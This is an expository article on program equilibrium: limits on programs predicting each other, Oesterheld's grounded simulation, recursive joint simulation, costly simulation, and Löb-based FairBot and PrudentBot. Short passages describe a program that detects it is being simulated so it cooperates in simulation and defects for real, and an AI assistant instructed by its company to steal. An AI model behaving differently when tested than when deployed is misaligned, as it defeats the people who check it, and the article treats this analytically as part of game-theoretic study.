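*Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) gives an example of the resulting gaps. Machines can solve some problems in time proportional to *n*² log² *n* but not in time proportional to *n*².

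The logarithm in the theorem appears because the proof uses a universal machine, which can run any program it is given but is slower than those programs by a logarithmic factor. Zwirn and Delahaye also show that nobody can speed up a universal machine by more than a factor of about log² *n*. Running a program is therefore close to the fastest prediction method that works for any program.

Hartmanis, Stearns and Philip Lewis proved a similar theorem for memory in the same year. Researchers have made only partial progress towards a time hierarchy theorem for programs that toss coins, according to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026).

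These theorems describe how the computing resources needed grow as inputs get longer, so they don't limit any single prediction. As Zwirn and Delahaye point out, the fastest program for producing a particular answer just prints it, though *A* still has to find out which answer to print.

### Sharing a processor

Suppose two programs, *A* and *B*, take turns, one step at a time, on a processor that executes a million steps a second. *B* needs 1,000,000 steps to make its choice, which does not depend on *A*. *A* simulates *B* with an interpreter that takes ten steps to carry out each of *B*'s instructions.

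*B* makes its choice after two seconds. By then *A* has also had 1,000,000 steps, but it has simulated only the first 100,000 of *B*'s. *A* then has the processor to itself and needs another nine seconds to finish, so it learns *B*'s choice after eleven seconds. If the rules allowed *A* to read *B*'s output, it could have learned the choice nine seconds earlier. The table compares this with three other arrangements.

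| Arrangement | *A* knows *B*'s choice after | *B* chooses after |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B* take turns | 11 seconds | 2 seconds |
| *B* waits until *A* has finished | 10 seconds | 11 seconds |
| *A* has its own processor, 20 times as fast | 0.5 seconds | 1 second |
| *A* and *B* take turns, but *A* has a 50-step shortcut | 0.0001 seconds | about 1 second |

If *B* waits, *A* can finish its simulation before *B* takes its first step. But if each program waits for the other's choice before starting, neither ever starts.

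A faster processor helps *A* only if it makes up for the slowdown from interpreting *B*. Here *A* needs more than ten times *B*'s speed to finish first. If *A* could run *B*'s instructions directly, any speed advantage would be enough.

A shortcut can save much more time than a faster processor. Suppose *B* adds up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000,000, one at a time, and cooperates if the total is even. The sum of the first *n* whole numbers is *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so once *A* has recognised what *B* is doing, it can calculate the total directly as 500,000,500,000 and predict that *B* will cooperate.

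Whether a late prediction is useless depends on the game. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has to finish before the chooser acts. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players don't have to choose at the same moment, as long as neither sees the other's move. If *A* has a minute to choose, it can use a prediction that takes eleven seconds, even though *B* chose after two seconds.

### Whether a shortcut exists

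Some processes can be predicted without computing every step. Maimon's example is the moons of Jupiter, whose motion is so regular that predicting it far into the future takes hardly more computation than predicting it for the near future. Other processes seem to have no such shortcut. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its state after *n* steps without going through all the steps. He conjectured that most processes are like this.

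Zwirn and Delahaye examine the idea using elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At every step, a rule sets each cell's new colour based on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. From a single black cell, the pattern can spread by one cell on each side at every step, so simulating *n* steps takes about *n*² cell updates, or about a million for 1,000 steps.

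Under rule 158, the row after *n* steps follows a simple repeating pattern, so a program can write it out directly in time proportional to *n*. After 1,000 steps, the row has 2,001 cells. Rule 90 has a shortcut too. Zwirn and Delahaye know of no shortcut for rule 30 or for rule 110, which Matthew Cook proved can carry out any computation.

Zwirn and Delahaye loosen Wolfram's definition, because a program could avoid the exact states of a process by going through slightly altered versions of them. They call a function irreducible if every program that computes its *n*th value, for all *n*, must produce data along the way from which one could quickly recover each earlier value in turn. They show that no program can compute the *n*th value of such a function faster, apart from a constant factor, than the most efficient program that lists all the values in order. To prove this, they add the quick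 recoveries to any program that computes the *n*th value. The resulting program lists all the values and takes hardly any longer, so the original cannot be much faster than the most efficient program that lists them.

They leave open whether any particular function is irreducible, but suggest rule 30, rule 110 and several functions from arithmetic as candidates. At least one of these, the powers of 2 written in decimal, does have a shortcut. Nine squarings and five doublings turn 2 into 2^1000, and for large powers, with fast multiplication methods, this is much faster than repeated doubling. An agent that can't find a shortcut to another agent's decision therefore has little reason to conclude that none exists.

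Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, ask whether even a slow prediction has to follow the original process. They imagine scanning a cook's home one evening, then locking the data and a computer in a safe. The computer simulates the cook to find out what he will make for breakfast, and may finish only after he has eaten. Krumm and Müller conjecture that any universal machine must use some form of step-by-step simulation to reproduce the results of most programs, however long it takes. The universal machines in standard textbooks work this way, but Krumm and Müller do not settle whether all of them must. If the conjecture is true, a predictor that can handle any opponent would usually have to simulate the opponent's deliberations, though it might still have shortcuts for some opponents.

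### Predicting an agent with fewer resources

Aaronson (2013), in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, replies that none of these arguments rules out one agent, Alice, predicting another, Bob, as long as Alice has a little more computing power. Aaronson compares Alice to a program that can simulate any *n*²-step program in *n*^2.0001 steps. The time hierarchy theorem excludes only simulations that take significantly fewer than *n*² steps.

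The comparison describes growth as *n* becomes very large. At ordinary sizes, the simulator's overhead can matter more, as it does in the shared-processor example, where *A* needs over ten times *B*'s speed. Aaronson's main point still holds, because Alice needs only limited extra power and may well have it.

Aaronson accepts that Alice must keep her prediction from Bob until he has acted, but she can still prove afterwards that she knew what he would do. She could seal the prediction in an envelope for Bob to open once he has chosen, or send him an encrypted version that she can't alter later and keep the key until he has acted. Aaronson thinks that if Alice could do this reliably, it would change Bob's view of himself as much as hearing the predictions beforehand would.

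Lloyd also accepts that a computer might one day simulate a brain faster than the brain works, and so reach the brain's decision before the brain does. He and Aaronson differ mainly over what this would mean for free will. Lloyd emphasises that Bob still could not foresee his own decisions, while Aaronson thinks Alice's predictions are the greater threat to Bob's freedom. The obstacle Aaronson takes seriously is the physical difficulty of learning enough about Bob's brain. A program that can read another program's source code and input does not face this difficulty.

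### Limits that apply to every pair

Lloyd's result and the time hierarchy theorem are about worst cases, which an agent may never meet. The halting test also takes 2^*n* steps only in the worst case, since many programs stop or begin to repeat themselves much sooner. Irreducibility would limit predictions of particular agents only if their decision procedures are irreducible.

The memory limit, by contrast, applies to every pair of programs that try to hold separate running copies of each other. A similar limit applies to time. Suppose *A* simulates *B* from start to finish before choosing, and *B* does the same with *A*. If *A* takes *a* steps in all and *B* takes *b*, then *A* needs at least *b* steps for the simulation and at least one more to choose, so *a* is greater than *b*. By the same reasoning, *b* is greater than *a*. Both can't be true, so at most one of the programs can simulate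 the other's full run. Faster processors don't help, because they don't change the number of steps.

Both limits concern complete step-by-step simulation. Two programs may still predict each other if at least one skips part of the other's run or works out the result without running the other at all.

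## The view that simulation works if it is made to stop

If two programs each simulate the other before choosing a move, neither ever chooses one. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this by having each program occasionally cooperate without simulating the other. He and several co-authors have since extended the idea to games with more players, to simulation that costs money, and to simulations that contain all the players at once. They accept that no program can predict every other program, but argue that agents can still cooperate by simulating each other if the simulations are sure to end.

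### The grounded program

Grounded simulation skips the simulating step with a small fixed probability, ε. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the program is:

```
GroundedProgram(opponent):
    with probability ε: return cooperate
    otherwise:
        move = run opponent on the text of GroundedProgram
        return move
```

When two copies meet, each will probably start by running the other, and the simulated copy will probably run the first one again. But every run has probability ε of ending the chain. The chance that the chain goes on for more than *k* runs is (1 − ε)^*k*, which approaches zero as *k* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its average length, including the player's own run, is 1/ε runs, or 20 when ε is 0.05. The deepest run cooperates, the run above it copies that move, and so on up to the real player, so both players always cooperate and earn 3 each.

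This is consistent with the rule that two programs can't each simulate the other's full run, because each run uses its own coin tosses. *A* simulates a complete run of *B*'s program, but not the run that *B* actually makes. For example, the real *A* might need a chain of 12 runs, in which case the *B* it simulates needs 11, while the real *B*, with different coin tosses, might need 30.

The grounded program predicts some opponents poorly. Against a contrarian program built on it, the chain of simulations still ends, but the two players' moves match only about half the time. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ε at 0.05, the contrarian program gets about 2.31 on average, less than the 3 it could have had by cooperating.

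Oesterheld compares the grounded program to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The grounded program's blind cooperation corresponds to the first round, and its simulation corresponds to the previous round. Oesterheld proves that strategies of this kind keep their properties when turned into programs for a single game. For example, tit for tat loses a little to a constant defector, but only in the first round. The grounded program also loses a little, because it cooperates blindly with probability ε.

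Unlike the self-recognising programs of Howard and Tennenholtz, the grounded program responds only to what its opponent does. The opponent can be a program too complicated for anyone to analyse, such as a large neural network. Oesterheld shows in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) that the grounded program also forms a cooperative equilibrium with programs that use a different method, which is to cooperate once they have proved that their opponent will.

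### How large ε can be

A player who faces the grounded program can submit any program that finishes. Only the probability *q* that this program defects affects the result, because the grounded program runs it with fresh coin tosses. The grounded program then defects with probability (1 − ε)*q*. Weighting the four payoffs by their probabilities gives the other player an average of

3 − (1 − 3ε)*q* − (1 − ε)*q*².

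A constant defector has *q* = 1 and earns 1 + 4ε, or 1.2 when ε is 0.05. Cooperation can earn 3, which is at least as much as long as ε is at most 1/2.

Occasional defection is harder to deter than constant defection. A player who defects with a small probability *q* nearly always meets a cooperator when defecting, and so earns 5 instead of 3. But the grounded program defects with probability (1 − ε)*q*, which usually reduces the player's earnings from 3 to 0. The loss outweighs the gain for every *q* only if ε is at most 1/3. If ε were 0.4, constant defection would earn 2.6, but defecting one time in six would earn about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 earned by constant cooperation.

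With these payoffs, two grounded programs are therefore in equilibrium for any ε up to 1/3. The limit depends on the game, and Oesterheld specifies only a small probability when he summarises his result. In an interview by Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, he uses a version in which each player adds either 1 to their own payoff or 3 to the other's. A player gains 1 by defecting and loses 3 if the other defects, so the limit in that version is 2/3.

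A smaller ε leaves less for defectors to exploit, but makes the chains longer:

| ε | Average runs per player | Chance of more than 100 runs | A constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3 | practically zero | 2.33 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.003% | 1.40 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.6% | 1.20 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 1.04 |

Filan objects that long chains are wasteful, since the programs simulate each other many times without gaining any information. Oesterheld agrees, but suggests that a program could analyse its opponent's code before running it. If it detected another grounded program, it could infer that every chain ends in cooperation and skip the simulation. It could still simulate other opponents.

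### Opponents that always cooperate

The grounded program also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could earn 5 by defecting. Filan considers this a serious fault. He points out that most things an agent meets are not agents, and that an agent that treated a water bottle as a possible partner would do badly. In real tournaments, some people also submit poorly designed programs that one would want to exploit.

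Oesterheld replies that submitting an unconditional cooperator may be less naive than it looks. Its author might have chosen at random between submitting it and submitting a second program, which cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first. An agent that meets the unconditional cooperator could therefore be in a simulation run by the second program. Defecting would earn 5 if the encounter is real, but would lose the second program's cooperation if it is simulated. Oesterheld thinks this is a good reason to cooperate with opponents whose authors know the theory, but a poor one in a tournament full of beginners.

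Oesterheld also doubts that anyone has a satisfactory way to identify unconditional cooperators. To identify one, a program would need to know whether its opponent would still cooperate if the program defected. A player in a repeated game can find out by defecting once, but in a single game between fixed programs, the program may never defect, and the answer depends on exactly what one imagines changing. Programs can check for specific signs, such as an opponent that never uses its input, but Oesterheld regards such checks as tricks.

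### Three or more players

With three players, the natural program would run both opponents and cooperate only if both cooperate. Each run then starts two new runs with probability 1 − ε, so it starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. When ε is 0.05, the average is 1.9, and the tenth level has about 613 runs on average.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) proves that such a process usually runs forever. Let *h* be the probability that a run finishes. A run finishes if it skips the simulation, or if it simulates and both new runs finish, so *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). The probability of finishing within a given number of levels starts at ε and never rises above the smaller solution. For ε = 0.05, the programs therefore have at most about a 5 percent chance of ever choosing a move. Setting ε above 1/2 would make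 the runs end, but each program would then cooperate without simulating more than half the time.

A program sometimes needs to simulate only one of its opponents. In a three-player dilemma that Cooper and colleagues describe, each cooperator adds 1 to everyone's payoff, including their own, and each defector keeps 2 instead. A program can cooperate outright with probability ε and otherwise pick one opponent at random, run it and copy its move. If one player defects with probability *q* and the other two run this program, each of them defects with probability *q*(1 − ε)/(1 + ε), because it may copy the defector either directly or through the other program. Defecting raises the defector's payoff by 1, and each opponent that defects in response lowers it by 1, so defecting brings no expected gain as long as ε is at most 1/3.

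This works because defection punishes everyone, so nobody needs to know who started it. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can move 3 units from player 2 to player 3 or the other way round. Player 2 gains a net 5 by defecting. If player 3 defects in response, player 2 loses only 3, so the threat is too weak unless player 1 takes another 3. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees a defection, it can't tell whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player 3 for defecting. Cooper and colleagues show that programs limited to one simulation cannot make full cooperation stable in this game.

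### Making all the simulations stop together

In their solution, each program sets how deep its simulations will go before it starts any of them. Instead of using coin tosses, each program receives an endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1 and selects which part of a list to pass to the programs it runs. For example, suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02.

1. The program looks for the first number below 0.05. This is the fourth, so the program will simulate three rounds before making its own move.
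2. It runs every player's program, including its own, on the list from the fourth number onwards. These copies find 0.02 at the start and choose at once, without simulating anyone. Their moves make up the first round.
3. It runs all the programs again on the list from the third number onwards. These copies simulate one round and then choose, which gives the second round.
4. It does the same with the list from the second number onwards, which gives the third round.
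5. It chooses its own move in response to all three rounds.

Every simulated program has fewer rounds to simulate than the program running it, so the process always ends, with any number of players. The program also gets a history of play, so it can identify which player defected first or use a grim trigger, which cooperates until someone defects and then defects in every later round.

The number of runs still multiplies at each level, and for small ε the average running time is infinite even though the programs finish with probability 1. But most of these runs are duplicates. With *n* players, each round contains only *n* different runs, so a program that stores and reuses its results has a finite average running time. This time grows no faster than some fixed power of 1/ε, as long as choosing a move from the history is quick.

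If all the players receive the same list, this method can achieve nearly every payoff that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. Cooper and colleagues prove that, for small enough ε, the only possible exceptions are payoffs that give some player no more than the others could limit it to. Both this result and Tennenholtz's are folk theorems, meaning they show that a wide range of payoffs is possible in equilibrium.

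In this setting, programs also have private random numbers, which a deviating program could use to behave differently in simulation than in reality. Rice's theorem rules out a general test of whether its move depended on those numbers, so the other programs check whether it read them at all, and can punish it if it did.

The players could make a shared list themselves. Each would put a random string of bits in its program, and the programs would combine the strings and generate the list from the result. As long as at least one player chooses its string at random, the others can't influence the combination. However, a finite string allows only a limited number of rounds, and a program that detected it was in the last possible round could safely defect, because no other program could be simulating it. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this impractical to exploit, but they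 leave the question open.

### Without shared randomness

If each program has only its own list, it has to pass that list to the opponents it simulates. The real opponents use different numbers, so the program learns how they might behave but not what they will do.

A trust game shows why this matters. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2, in which case it doubles to $6. Player 2 can be greedy and keep all $6, or be fair and return $4, keeping $2. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 is fair. If player 2 is greedy a quarter of the time, player 1 sends the money three times in four, and player 2 earns $2.25 on average. That is more than the $2 from always being fair, so the fair outcome is not an equilibrium. Cooper and colleagues have player 1 run two independent simulations and send the money only if both are fair.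 The same player 2 then earns about $1.69 on average, and no amount of greed earns more than $2.

Two independent samples are safe in this game because player 2's program never runs player 1's. If both programs took several independent samples of each other, the number of simulations could explode as it does with three players.

The method still works fully in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions, one from each player's move. The game with the two possible cheats is one of these. If player 2 cheats with probability *q*, it gains 5*q* and loses at least 6*q*(1 − ε), so cooperation is stable when ε is below 1/6.

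The approach fails in a game about three pirates with 30 gold pieces. If they all cooperate, each gets 10. If any defect, the two lowest-numbered defectors get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. Each pirate can also hire a lawyer. One lawyer can't stop a defector, but two or more enforce an even split that leaves each pirate with 9.

With a shared list, the pirates can sustain full cooperation, because two of them can always hold the third to 9 pieces. Without one, pirate 1 can defect with probability 3/4 so that each of the others sees the defection with probability at most 3/4, independently of the other. Often only one of them sees it, and a single lawyer is not enough to punish pirate 1. However the others respond, pirate 1 averages at least 10.65 pieces, compared with 10 from cooperating.

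Cooper and colleagues then prove that no other program in a broad class can do better. The class covers programs that use the others' code only by running it, and that don't deliberately loop forever as a punishment. The proof for the pirates treats each program as having a random depth of simulation:

1. Find the greatest depth that pirate 1 reaches with probability at least 3/4, and let pirate 1 defect whenever it is at that depth or deeper.
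2. Pirate 2 can see this only from at least one level deeper. To deter pirate 1, pirate 2 must reach that level with probability at least 3/4.
3. Now let pirate 2 defect from that level onwards. By the same reasoning, pirate 1 must reach a level deeper still with probability at least 3/4.
4. This contradicts the choice of depth in step 1.

Tennenholtz's programs compare program texts, so they can sustain cooperation among the pirates without shared randomness. Simulation is less sensitive to how a program is written, but it can't reach some of the outcomes that text comparison can. Nobody has worked out exactly which outcomes simulation can reach.

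### When simulation costs something

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) consider games in which only one player can simulate the other, and doing so deducts from that player's payoff. Because simulation runs only one way, there is no regress, but the simulator has to decide whether the information is worth the deduction.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 and could let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has told it to steal, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble takes $150,000. Without simulation, Alice expects theft and declines. Bobble then shares some source code, so Alice can spend $7,000 to have a programmer test what the assistant will do.

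This produces a new equilibrium in which Bobble cheats with probability 7/100. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. Bobble earns $25,000 on average from either policy, since cheating brings in $150,000 but succeeds only one time in six. Alice is also indifferent, since a simulation costs $7,000 and has a 7/100 chance of saving her $100,000. She gains $16,250 on average, and both are better off than if she had walked away.

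Bobble can't be perfectly honest in this equilibrium. If it were, Alice would save the $7,000 and never check, and Bobble could then cheat. Lowering the price of simulation makes Bobble more honest but doesn't make Alice check more often. At $1,000, Bobble cheats one time in a hundred, and Alice still checks five times in six, the rate that keeps Bobble indifferent between cheating and being honest. Above $20,000, checking is no longer worth the money and the new equilibrium disappears. The old one, in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away without checking, exists at any price of zero or more.

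Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap simulation makes an equilibrium possible that is better for both players whenever lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation. In other games it can do harm:

- In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, simulation can only help the simulator. If one player has to guess another's number, being able to simulate the other player gives the number away.
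- Simulation can also hurt the simulator, even if it is free and optional. A player who is sure to see and respond to the other's move lets the other commit to whichever move brings the more favourable response.
- Both players can lose. Two partners could build a business worth 100 to each, with the profits behind a password that the second partner picks. If the first can simulate the second, the first can learn the password and steal the money. The second foresees this and refuses to start the business.

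In some games, both players benefit from simulation only if its price is neither very low nor very high. So predicting another agent accurately doesn't always help the predictor, let alone both players.

### Recursive joint simulation

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) replaces the players' separate simulations with one device that simulates all of them together. The real players watch the simulated ones play before making their own choices.

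A single layer of simulation doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Players who have watched a simulation know that they are real and that nobody will respond to their moves, so they defect. In the recursive version, the simulated players first watch a simulation too, and so do the players inside that one. To keep this from continuing forever, the device rejects each request for a simulation with a fixed probability, such as 1 percent. Players whose request is rejected have to choose immediately. Their moves appear on the screen of the players one level up, who choose next, and so on up to the real players, whose moves are the only ones that affect anyone's payoff.

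A player that has seen seven nested simulations can't tell whether there are more layers above. With a 1 percent refusal rate, the chance of being real is 1 percent, however many simulations the player has seen. If everyone uses a grim trigger, a defector earns 5 if it is real. Otherwise its defection triggers defection in every layer above, and the real player that it cares about earns 1. Defecting is therefore worth 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.04, compared with 3 for cooperating. With these payoffs, cooperation is stable for any refusal rate up to 1/2.

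Kovarik and colleagues prove that this set-up is equivalent to an ordinary repeated game that has a fixed chance of ending after every round. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. In the simulation set-up, only the last round counts, and round *k* is the last with probability *p*^(*k*−1)(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of going on after each round. In the repeated game every round counts, and round *k* has this same weight once the total is scaled to match a single game.

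The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies for any number of players. It allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and one player could force another to accept being cheated whenever the number of nested simulations is a multiple of ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect few such cases in practice, because players would have to agree to use the device and would agree only if they expected to gain.

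A fixed limit on the number of simulations is a more serious problem. If the device can run at most three simulations, players who have seen three know that they are real, so they defect. Players who have seen two then know that their moves can't change what happens above them, so they defect too, and the same reasoning leads players at each deeper level to defect. Cooperation fails for the same reason in a Prisoner's Dilemma repeated a known number of times. Every real computer has some limit, so this kind of cooperation depends on the players not knowing exactly what the limit is. Some other games allow cooperation even when the limit is known.

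### What a simulator needs

All these methods require access to the other player's program, either directly or through a device that can run it. The owner may have good reasons to refuse, for example if the program contains trade secrets or a password. The program also has to be the one that will play. Kovařík and colleagues note in their paper on costly simulation that the other side could hand over fake code, or change the code after sharing it.

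The simulated program must also be unable to detect that it is being simulated. A program that could detect this would cooperate in simulation and defect in the real game. Against the grounded program, it would earn 5 every time and leave the grounded program with 0. This can't happen in a program game where a program's only inputs are its opponent's text and fresh random numbers, because those look the same in simulation and in the real game. A program that could also read a clock or measure its free memory might find a difference.

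Kovarik and colleagues argue that for some artificial agents the condition is easy to meet. In their example, Alice and Bob each want to give to a charity if the other does too. They send programs to a third person, Cecile, who is authorized to donate up to $100,000 on behalf of each of them. Each program receives only a list of the donations from the nested simulations and returns a number. If Cecile's computer is secure, neither program can detect whether its answer will move real money.

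If the programs had to make the payments themselves, through their owners' online bank accounts, Cecile would need to build copies of the banks' systems that the programs couldn't tell apart from the originals. Kovarik and colleagues expect the difficulty to rise sharply with an agent's contact with the outside world. They suggest looking for agents that are capable enough to do a particular task but simple enough to simulate convincingly.

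## The view that agents should prove things about each other instead

A program can sometimes find out what another program will do without running it, for example by using a formula in place of a million additions. Several writers propose that each player in a program game do this by reading the other's source code and searching for a proof that the other will cooperate. A theorem of logic shows that this search can succeed, even though what each program can prove depends on what the other can prove, and a similar circularity makes mutual simulation fail.

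### Slepnev's puzzles

In 2010, Vladimir Slepnev posted two puzzles on LessWrong under the name Cousin it, with solutions in *AI cooperation in practice*. The first is about a single program with access to its own source code. It searches every possible proof up to some enormous length for one showing that the program itself returns 1. If it finds one, it returns 1. Otherwise it searches in the same way for a proof that it returns 2, then 3, and if all three searches fail it returns 0.

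Slepnev's answer is that the program returns 1. The natural guess is 0, because the program returns 1 only if it finds a proof that it does, and any such proof seems circular.

In the second puzzle, two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each searches for a proof that both will make the same move, cooperates if it finds one, and otherwise defects. They may use different proof systems and different limits on proof length. Slepnev answers that they both cooperate.

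Programs of this kind don't cooperate with everyone. If one of them found a proof that its move would match a constant defector's, it would cooperate, the moves would differ, and the proof's conclusion would be false. So if the proof system is sound (it proves only true statements), the program finds no such proof and defects. Its move then matches the defector's, but the program can't prove this within its limit.

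### FairBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, study a simpler program called FairBot:

```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that opponent cooperates with FairBot:
        return cooperate
    otherwise: return defect
```

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so a statement of arithmetic can describe what a program does or what Peano arithmetic can prove.

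FairBot is unexploitable, meaning that no opponent can defect while FairBot cooperates. FairBot cooperates only when it finds a proof in Peano arithmetic that the opponent cooperates too, and assuming Peano arithmetic is sound, anything it proves is true.

Less obviously, a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length cooperates with itself, as long as the limit is high enough. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) describe asking audiences of about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what this version would do against itself. Around 95 percent guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

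Slepnev's proof relies on Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. It states that if a formal system proves "if P is provable, then P", the system also proves P. The quoted statement means that the system can be trusted about P, so a system can prove its own reliability only about statements it can prove anyway. For example, if Peano arithmetic proved "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it is true", it would also prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers.

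For FairBot, the implication follows directly from the code, because a proof of cooperation causes cooperation. Barasz and colleagues derive the result for two FairBots that may be written differently. Let A be "the first cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first", and write □A for "A is provable". Peano arithmetic can prove each of these lines:

1. □A → B, and □B → A. Each program cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
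2. (□A and □B) → (A and B). This combines the two halves of line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B). A proof of both statements contains a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B). This follows from lines 3 and 2.
5. A and B. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Peano arithmetic proves that both programs cooperate, so each FairBot has the proof it needs, and both earn 3. The proof doesn't require the two texts to be identical. Howard's self-recogniser would defect against a version of itself that had a few extra spaces or was written in a different programming language, but two FairBots that differed in these ways would still cooperate.

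The outcome depends on what the programs search for. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Two copies of this program defect against each other, even though it seems more generous than FairBot. The same five-line argument applies with "defects" in place of "cooperates", so each copy finds a proof that the other defects.

### How a finite proof closes the circle

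The proof of Löb's theorem uses three rules about provability:

- If the system proves P, it also proves □P.
- If "P → Q" and P are both provable, so is Q. In symbols, □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- If P is provable, it is provable that P is provable. In symbols, □P → □□P.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians can construct by a method similar to quining. Call the sentence S, and let it be equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Assume that the system proves □P → P. The proof then runs as follows:

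1. S ↔ (□S → P), by the construction of S.
2. □S → □(□S → P), from line 1 and the first two rules.
3. □S → (□□S → □P), from line 2 and the second rule.
4. □S → □P, from line 3 and the third rule.
5. □S → P, from line 4 and the assumption.
6. S, because line 5 is equivalent to S.
7. □S, from line 6 and the first rule.
8. P, from lines 5 and 7.

Slepnev's solution to his first puzzle goes through much the same steps, with a limit on the length of the proof at each one.

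James Payor found a simpler route to cooperation that needs neither the self-referring sentence nor the third rule. Payor's lemma says that if a system proves □(□P → P) → P, it proves P. The whole proof takes six lines:

1. P → (□P → P), which is true whatever P is.
2. □P → □(□P → P), from line 1 and the first two rules.
3. □(□P → P) → P, by assumption.
4. □P → P, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□P → P), from line 4 and the first rule.
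6. P, from lines 3 and 5.

To use the lemma, let P be "everyone cooperates", and have each program cooperate if it can prove □P → P, which means that if universal cooperation is provable, it will happen. If there is such a proof, all the programs cooperate, which is line 3. The lemma then shows that they all cooperate, for any number of players. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves □P → P also proves P, so these programs are unexploitable too.

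Critch and colleagues use the self-referring sentence to explain why mutual proof avoids the overflow that mutual simulation causes. A simulation has to run every level, but a proof can cover all the levels in a finite number of lines by using one sentence about itself. People who expect the search to fail imagine a proof that spells out that A proves that B proves that A proves, and so on without end. Neither program runs the other, so the memory and time limits that prevent two programs from fully simulating each other don't apply.

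The programs also don't need to interact while they run. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, imagines two FairBots on separate computers in separate rooms, set to print their moves at the same moment. Neither output affects the other. Even so, no program can exploit a cooperating FairBot by printing "defect", because FairBot would not have cooperated with a program that defects against it.

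### PrudentBot and modal agents

Like the grounded program, FairBot cooperates with opponents that always cooperate, so it earns 3 when it could earn 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a fault, for much the same reason as Filan. They give the example of a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital, but almost certainly won't. The virus in effect always cooperates, yet nobody would feel obliged to repay it by infecting their friends.

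Their alternative is PrudentBot, which makes a second check:

```
PrudentBot(opponent):
    if Peano arithmetic proves that
            opponent cooperates with PrudentBot,
       and PA+1 proves that
            opponent defects against a constant defector:
        return cooperate
    otherwise: return defect
```

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic plus an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. The second check needs this axiom because FairBot defects against a constant defector due to the absence of a proof that the defector cooperates. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such proof exists, since it would contradict the easy proof that the defector defects. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. With the extra axiom, the second check succeeds against FairBot and against PrudentBot itself. The first check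 is then circular in the same way as before, and Löb's theorem again produces cooperation. PrudentBot defects against a constant cooperator, which fails the second check, and like FairBot it can't be exploited.

FairBot and PrudentBot are both modal agents, named after modal logic, which is used to study provability. A modal agent's move depends only on whether certain statements are provable, and these statements can only be about what the opponent does against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents. Barasz and colleagues prove that a modal agent responds the same way to any two opponents whose behaviour is provably the same, even if their code differs. The self-recognising programs of Howard and Tennenholtz do not always do this, so they are not modal agents.

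They also prove that PrudentBot needs its second check, or something like it. If a modal agent considers only how its opponent treats it, and it provably cooperates with FairBot, it must also cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. FairBot provably cooperates with the modal agent too, so the agent can't distinguish the two opponents.

No modal agent does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with a constant defector. It therefore defects against PrudentBot, which sensibly defects against a constant defector. They also describe slower versions of FairBot, which rely on increasingly strong consistency assumptions. Any modal agent that defects against a constant defector fails to reach mutual cooperation with the slowest of these versions.

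No computer can fully implement these agents. FairBot, as defined above, has to know whether a proof of any length exists, and no algorithm can decide that for every statement. A program that searched for a proof would run forever if none existed. However, the result of a match between two modal agents can always be computed, and Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a program that does so. This doesn't conflict with the halting problem, because modal agents are a narrow class of opponents.

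### Putting a limit on the proofs

If FairBot gives up after checking all proofs of up to *k* characters, it becomes an ordinary program that always halts. This version is usually called DupocBot, from "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". With the same limit, the program that cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection is called CupodBot. Both need a reasonably large *k* to be useful. Critch and colleagues point out that 10 characters are too few even to prove that a constant defector defects, while a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be plenty.

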